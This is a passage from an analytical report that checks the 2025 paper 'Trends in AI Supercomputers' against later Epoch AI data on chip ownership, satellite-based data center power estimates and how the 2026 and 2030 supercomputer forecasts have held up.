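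The country shares also depend heavily on single machines. Colossus alone slightly exceeds the recorded total for China, and without it the American share would fall from 75% to about 70% and the Chinese share would rise to about 19%. The history of the Chinese share is even less certain. In the dataset, it rose from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell, but "Trends in AI Supercomputers" does not establish whether this really happened. If the peak is an artifact, missing American machines are the more likely cause, since the dataset had only 12% of IDC's total for China at the end of 2021.

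The American lead also depends on numerical precision:

| Measure (March 2025) | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 9.1×10<sup>20</sup> | 1.9×10<sup>20</sup> | 4.8 |
| H100-equivalents | 850,000 | 110,000 | 7.7 |

The 75% and 15% shares match the first row. The paper's text gives the American total as "almost 9 times larger", which matches neither row. H100-equivalents here use each machine's best precision, which raises the American total by about 85% but the Chinese total by only about 15%. Some of this difference may be real, because older chips gain nothing at 8 bits, but some may come from incomplete records, since Chinese sources often give a performance figure without the chip type or precision.

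A country's recorded total is also a poor guide to how much hardware it can soon install. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Huawei obtained about three million chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of export restrictions. RAND puts their combined computing power at about one million H100s, nine times what the dataset records for China. Many of the dies were for the 910C, which Huawei had yet to release widely, so the dataset did not necessarily miss a million H100-equivalents of working machines.

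### Later estimates of who owns the chips

Epoch AI has since estimated ownership from total chip sales instead of individual clusters. It says it infers sales mainly from chip makers' revenue, then divides the chips among owners using NVIDIA's statements about its customers, analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending. The figures therefore include companies that disclose nothing about their clusters.

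By this method, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about 25%, or five million H100-equivalents. Almost four million of those came from TPUs, which the 2025 dataset largely missed.

This supports the finding that companies own most of the capacity. The true share must be well above 71%, because xAI, CoreWeave and many smaller firms also own chips. But Epoch AI does not estimate a public share. It puts the American national laboratories in a category called "Other", together with smaller cloud companies and ordinary businesses. The ownership data begin in 2022, so they can't be used to check whether the public sector had 60% in 2019.

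Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership are less useful for the country shares, because they assign chips by the owner's nationality and American companies often build data centers abroad. They put Chinese companies' share of total computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025. The fairest comparison in the 2025 dataset is China's share measured in H100-equivalents, which was at most about 11%. The difference may reflect faster American growth during 2025 as well as errors in either source.

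China's 5% share excludes smuggled chips and the foreign cloud services that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise China's share to roughly 8 or 9%.

### A Chinese site seen from above

Outsiders can check satellite images, unlike the dataset's anonymized Chinese records. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* used such images to examine a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI sites. They used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat four buildings could remove, and from this estimated that the buildings could power 286 MW of computing equipment. Blurred fan blades and water vapor in the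 images helped show which buildings were running.

Three of the four were in operation, using an estimated 170 MW for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's record in its newer database. Cottier and Bye put the computing power of these three at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% as much as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The 90% interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, because the images show cooling equipment but not chips. Cottier and Bye inferred the chips from Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use.

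The earlier dataset correctly omits Horinger, whose first AI building began operating in June 2025. Cottier and Bye's study is good evidence that the largest Chinese sites are far smaller than the largest American ones, since they found only two other sites in China likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The study cannot confirm a national share of either 15% or 5%, because they estimate that the campus had used only 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold, and the rest could be spread over many smaller sites.

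## The extrapolation to 2030, later measurements and use in forecasting

To forecast the size of the leading AI supercomputer, Pilz and colleagues took Colossus as it stood in March 2025 and multiplied its figures by yearly growth rates of 2.5 for performance, 1.6 for chips, 2.0 for power and 1.9 for hardware cost. They describe this method as simplistic and suitable only for rough estimates.

| Date | H100-equivalents | Chips | Facility power | Hardware cost |
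|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| March 2025 (Colossus) | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7B |
| June 2026 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14B |
| June 2028 | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50B |
| June 2030 | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | $200B |
| June 2030, recalculated | 25 million | 2.4 million | 11 GW | $200B |

The first four rows come from "Trends in AI Supercomputers". The last row corrects a small dating error. The table labels the forecasts June, but they are calculated in whole years from March 2025. The 2026 row, for example, includes one year's growth (200,000 × 2.5 = 500,000 and 300 MW × 2 = 600 MW), but March 2025 to June 2026 is 15 months. The 2030 row includes five years of growth instead of five and a quarter. With the correction, power would be 300 MW × 2<sup>5.25</sup>, or about 11 GW. The cost would rise from $173 billion to $203 billion, both of which round to $200 billion.

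The choice of growth rate affects the extrapolation more than the missing quarter does. At best precision, power grew only 1.78× a year, and that rate would give about 6 GW in June 2030.

### Could anyone build it?

Pilz and colleagues asked whether the world could supply the chips, money and power for such a machine. For chips, they compared the two million it would need with global production in 2030. Their low case starts from two million chips a year and grows 1.3× annually, reaching 7.4 million. The high case starts from 4.5 million and doubles every year, reaching 144 million. One machine would therefore take between 1% and 27% of 2030 output. The 4.5 million figure is an upper estimate for H100s made in 2023 and 2024 combined, so the high case is slightly too high, but this barely changes the result. For comparison, Colossus's 200,000 chips equal 5–10% of the two to four million H100s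 that NVIDIA made in 2024.

The money also seemed attainable. The building would add about $90 billion to the $200 billion of hardware. In 2025 Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure and Amazon's cloud division more than $100 billion, while OpenAI announced up to $500 billion over four years for its Stargate project. Financing has since tightened. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In an August case study of Anthropic, however, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

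Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and in early 2025 they knew of no data center campus above 1 GW. They thought 2 GW was probably feasible in 2028, but that a 9 GW site would face severe problems with permits and equipment supply, and possibly local opposition. Other forecasts for 2030 are lower. The paper cites one of 6 GW. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* describes another, by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI, of more than 4 GW for a leading training run.

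A company that cannot get 9 GW in one place can divide a training run among several sites. Pilz and colleagues expected more developers to do this, as Google and OpenAI reportedly already had. What a company can train would then depend less on the size of its largest single machine and more on its total computing capacity.

### A database built from satellite images

Epoch AI's newer database, AI Data Centers, makes it possible to check the first part of the forecast. It began in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub, with 13 American sites, and by the end of November 2026 it had 99 sites in several countries. Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. The 2025 dataset covered 10–20%.

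Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements, satellite images and its own earlier dataset. Staff then look for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations in the images, and search local permit records for planned buildings and generators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the two formulas behind power estimates like the one for Horinger:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

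facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Peak PUE is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power at full capacity. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud and internet companies and 1.4 for other owners unless it has better evidence. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power. Owners disclose chip types for few sites, so Epoch AI usually infers them from the owner's recent purchases. Colossus 1 and 2 are exceptions because their owner published chip types and counts.

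For one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. But misidentifying the equipment can cause large errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated an impossible 1.5 GW for one building. It now expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Standard Amazon buildings remain difficult to estimate because their cooling equipment is hard to see from above.

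### How the 2026 forecast turned out

In June 2026 Epoch AI used the database to trace the record for computing capacity at a single site. Colossus 1 held the record in February 2025 with 200,000 H100-equivalents. The record then passed between sites owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and on May 28, 2026 Meta's Prometheus in Ohio reached about 760,000. The paper had projected 500,000 for June 2026, or about 630,000 if the full 15 months of growth are counted.

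Epoch AI put Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents by the end of November. The table below compares these two observations with several growth rates, all starting from 200,000 in March 2025.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | June 2026 | End of Nov. 2026 | June 2030 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.0× | Record holders, 2019–2025 | 480,000 | 670,000 | 8 million |
| 2.5× | Top-ten newcomers, 2019–2025 | 630,000 | 990,000 | 25 million |
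| 2.7× | Leading company machines, 2019–2025 | 690,000 | 1.1 million | 37 million |
| 3.3× | Record holders since August 2024 | 890,000 | 1.6 million | 105 million |
| Observed | | 760,000 | 1.5 million | – |

The forecast was somewhat low in the summer and clearly low by November. The summer difference is within the margin of error, since Epoch AI expects 80% of its capacity estimates for record holders to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value. The older record-holder rate of 2.0× was too slow on both dates.

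Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.3× a year, or a doubling every seven months, comes from a regression on about ten record-setting observations since August 2024. To test the estimate, Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and dates 1,000 times and refitted the line each time. The middle 90% of results ran from 2.3× to 5.1×. That range includes the earlier rate of 2.5×, so the evidence for an acceleration is weak. Extending such a short trend is also risky. If it continued to June 2030, one site would have 105 million H100-equivalents, about five times as many as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025.

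The two projects also measure different things:

- The paper's forecast defines H100-equivalents by 16-bit performance, while the new database uses 8-bit. This matters little for Prometheus and Colossus 2, because their owners mainly use recent NVIDIA chips, which gain about as much from 8 bits as the H100 does.
- The 3.3× rate describes record holders only, while the 2.5× rate comes from top-ten newcomers.
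- The database groups buildings up to about 10 km apart and does not require a network between them. A site can therefore be larger than any single machine in it.
- The paper forecasts facility power, while Epoch AI ranks sites by IT power, which is lower.
- Epoch AI's usual cost figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power includes $12 billion for land and construction. Only the other $26 billion is comparable to the paper's hardware cost.

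The methods agree fairly well once the last two differences are removed. The paper's overhead factor and PUE put facility power at 2.23 times the rated power of the chips, and the newer defaults give 2.1 to 2.4. Colossus's cost of $7 billion for 284 MW of IT power works out to about $25 billion per gigawatt, close to the newer figure of $26 billion.

Prometheus had 676 MW of IT power at the end of November, when its capacity was about 1% higher than in May. Scaling its figures back to May gives about 800 MW of facility power and $17 billion of hardware. The paper's power and cost forecasts for June were therefore also a little low, at 600 MW and $14 billion, or about 710 MW and $16 billion with the full 15 months of growth.

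### What is under construction

In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at one site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3× a year. Pilz and colleagues had found a doubling every 12 months. Computing capacity grew 3.3× a year, and the remaining factor of about 1.4 (3.3 ÷ 2.3) comes from more computing per watt.

Two sites had passed 1 GW of IT power by the end of November: Colossus 2 (1,246 MW) and New Carlisle in Indiana (1,037 MW), which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. New Carlisle had more than 1.5 times the IT power of Prometheus but only 6% more computing capacity, so a site's rank depends on the measure.

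Planned sites give an early indication for the 2028 row. The largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which is planned to have 2,263 MW of IT power by the second quarter of 2028. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the whole facility would use 2.7 GW. The paper's forecast for June 2028 is 2 GW, or 2.9 GW after correcting the dates. If the record kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's current size, it would exceed 4 GW of IT power by then. No listed project is that large.

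Planned computing capacity is also close to the 2.5× line. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents for that site at the end of 2028, when the line reaches about 5.9 million. In its June analysis, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. By then, Colossus 2 would have gone from well above the line in late 2026 to slightly below it by mid-2027. The record rises in large jumps as companies finish big sites, so comparing it with the line on a single date is a poor test of the trend.

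Construction plans are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) projected that Prometheus would reach 1 GW of facility power in May 2026, but Prometheus's IT power at the end of November implied only about 800 MW of facility power. The announcement also projected that Fairwater in Wisconsin would be fully operational by September 2027. The current projection is at least half a year later.

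Analysts disagree about whether power is now the main constraint. In *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, Morales (2026) reports an International Energy Agency study that found electricity production and distribution were barely keeping up with AI data centers. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) argue that skeptics exaggerate the obstacles. They count more than 24 GW at 40 campuses in advanced construction for delivery in 2027, and suggest that the shortage could move to chips. Those campuses average about 600 MW, so the industry can add a lot of power without building a single site near 9 GW.

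Some companies are also linking their sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across buildings and campuses as a growing focus, and ranks two Google clusters first and second by counting several campuses together. This fits what Pilz and colleagues expected, but it doesn't show that companies are linking sites because they lack power. The forecast for growth over the next few years has held up best, and nobody has yet tested whether a single site can reach 9 GW.

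### From a machine to a training run

Forecasters can use the projected machine to estimate how much computation a future training run might use. The paper's 2030 machine has a peak of 2×10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s. At 40% utilization for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it would perform:

2×10<sup>22</sup> × 0.40 × 8.64×10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 7×10<sup>28</sup> operations

This is about 3,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. The figure assumes that one training run uses the entire machine. If the tenfold gap between the largest company systems and the largest runs persists, the result falls to 7×10<sup>27</sup>, or about 300 times GPT-4.

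The length of the run matters too. Pilz and colleagues note that if the longest runs keep growing by 1.4× a year, they will last 16 months in 2030, which is probably longer than is efficient. A 16-month run on the whole machine would perform about 3×10<sup>29</sup> operations. Estimates of the run's total operations thus vary by a factor of almost 50 even for a machine of fixed size, and a developer that combines several sites could exceed the highest estimate.

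A November 2025 projection from Epoch AI itself casts doubt on the tenfold gap. It estimated that, if trends in training runs held, the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Extrapolating the growth trend of 2.5× per year puts the largest single machine at about 2.3 million at that date. A run of that size would therefore need all of the largest machine or chips from more than one site.

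### How others have used the data

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, lists existing and announced European AI data centers of at least 10 MW. Its sources include the dataset, Epoch AI's GPU clusters database, as well as company press releases and local newspapers. From this list, it estimates that Europe will have around 2 GW of AI data center capacity at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031, slightly more than 5% of the world total it projects.

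The dataset's low coverage is less of a problem for this purpose, because other sources can fill the gaps. The forecast has other weaknesses, which its authors acknowledge. Companies may never build some announced sites, and they may not yet have announced others. The projection of the world total starts from a compute forecast that the AI Futures Project published for its "AI 2027" scenario shortly before "Trends in AI Supercomputers" came out, and assumes somewhat slower growth. It does not rely on the dataset.

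The trade publication ITPro's article *$200 billion to build a data center?* repeats the paper's growth rates and uses its projected 2030 hardware cost in the headline. The $200 billion doesn't include the building, so a whole data center would cost about $290 billion.
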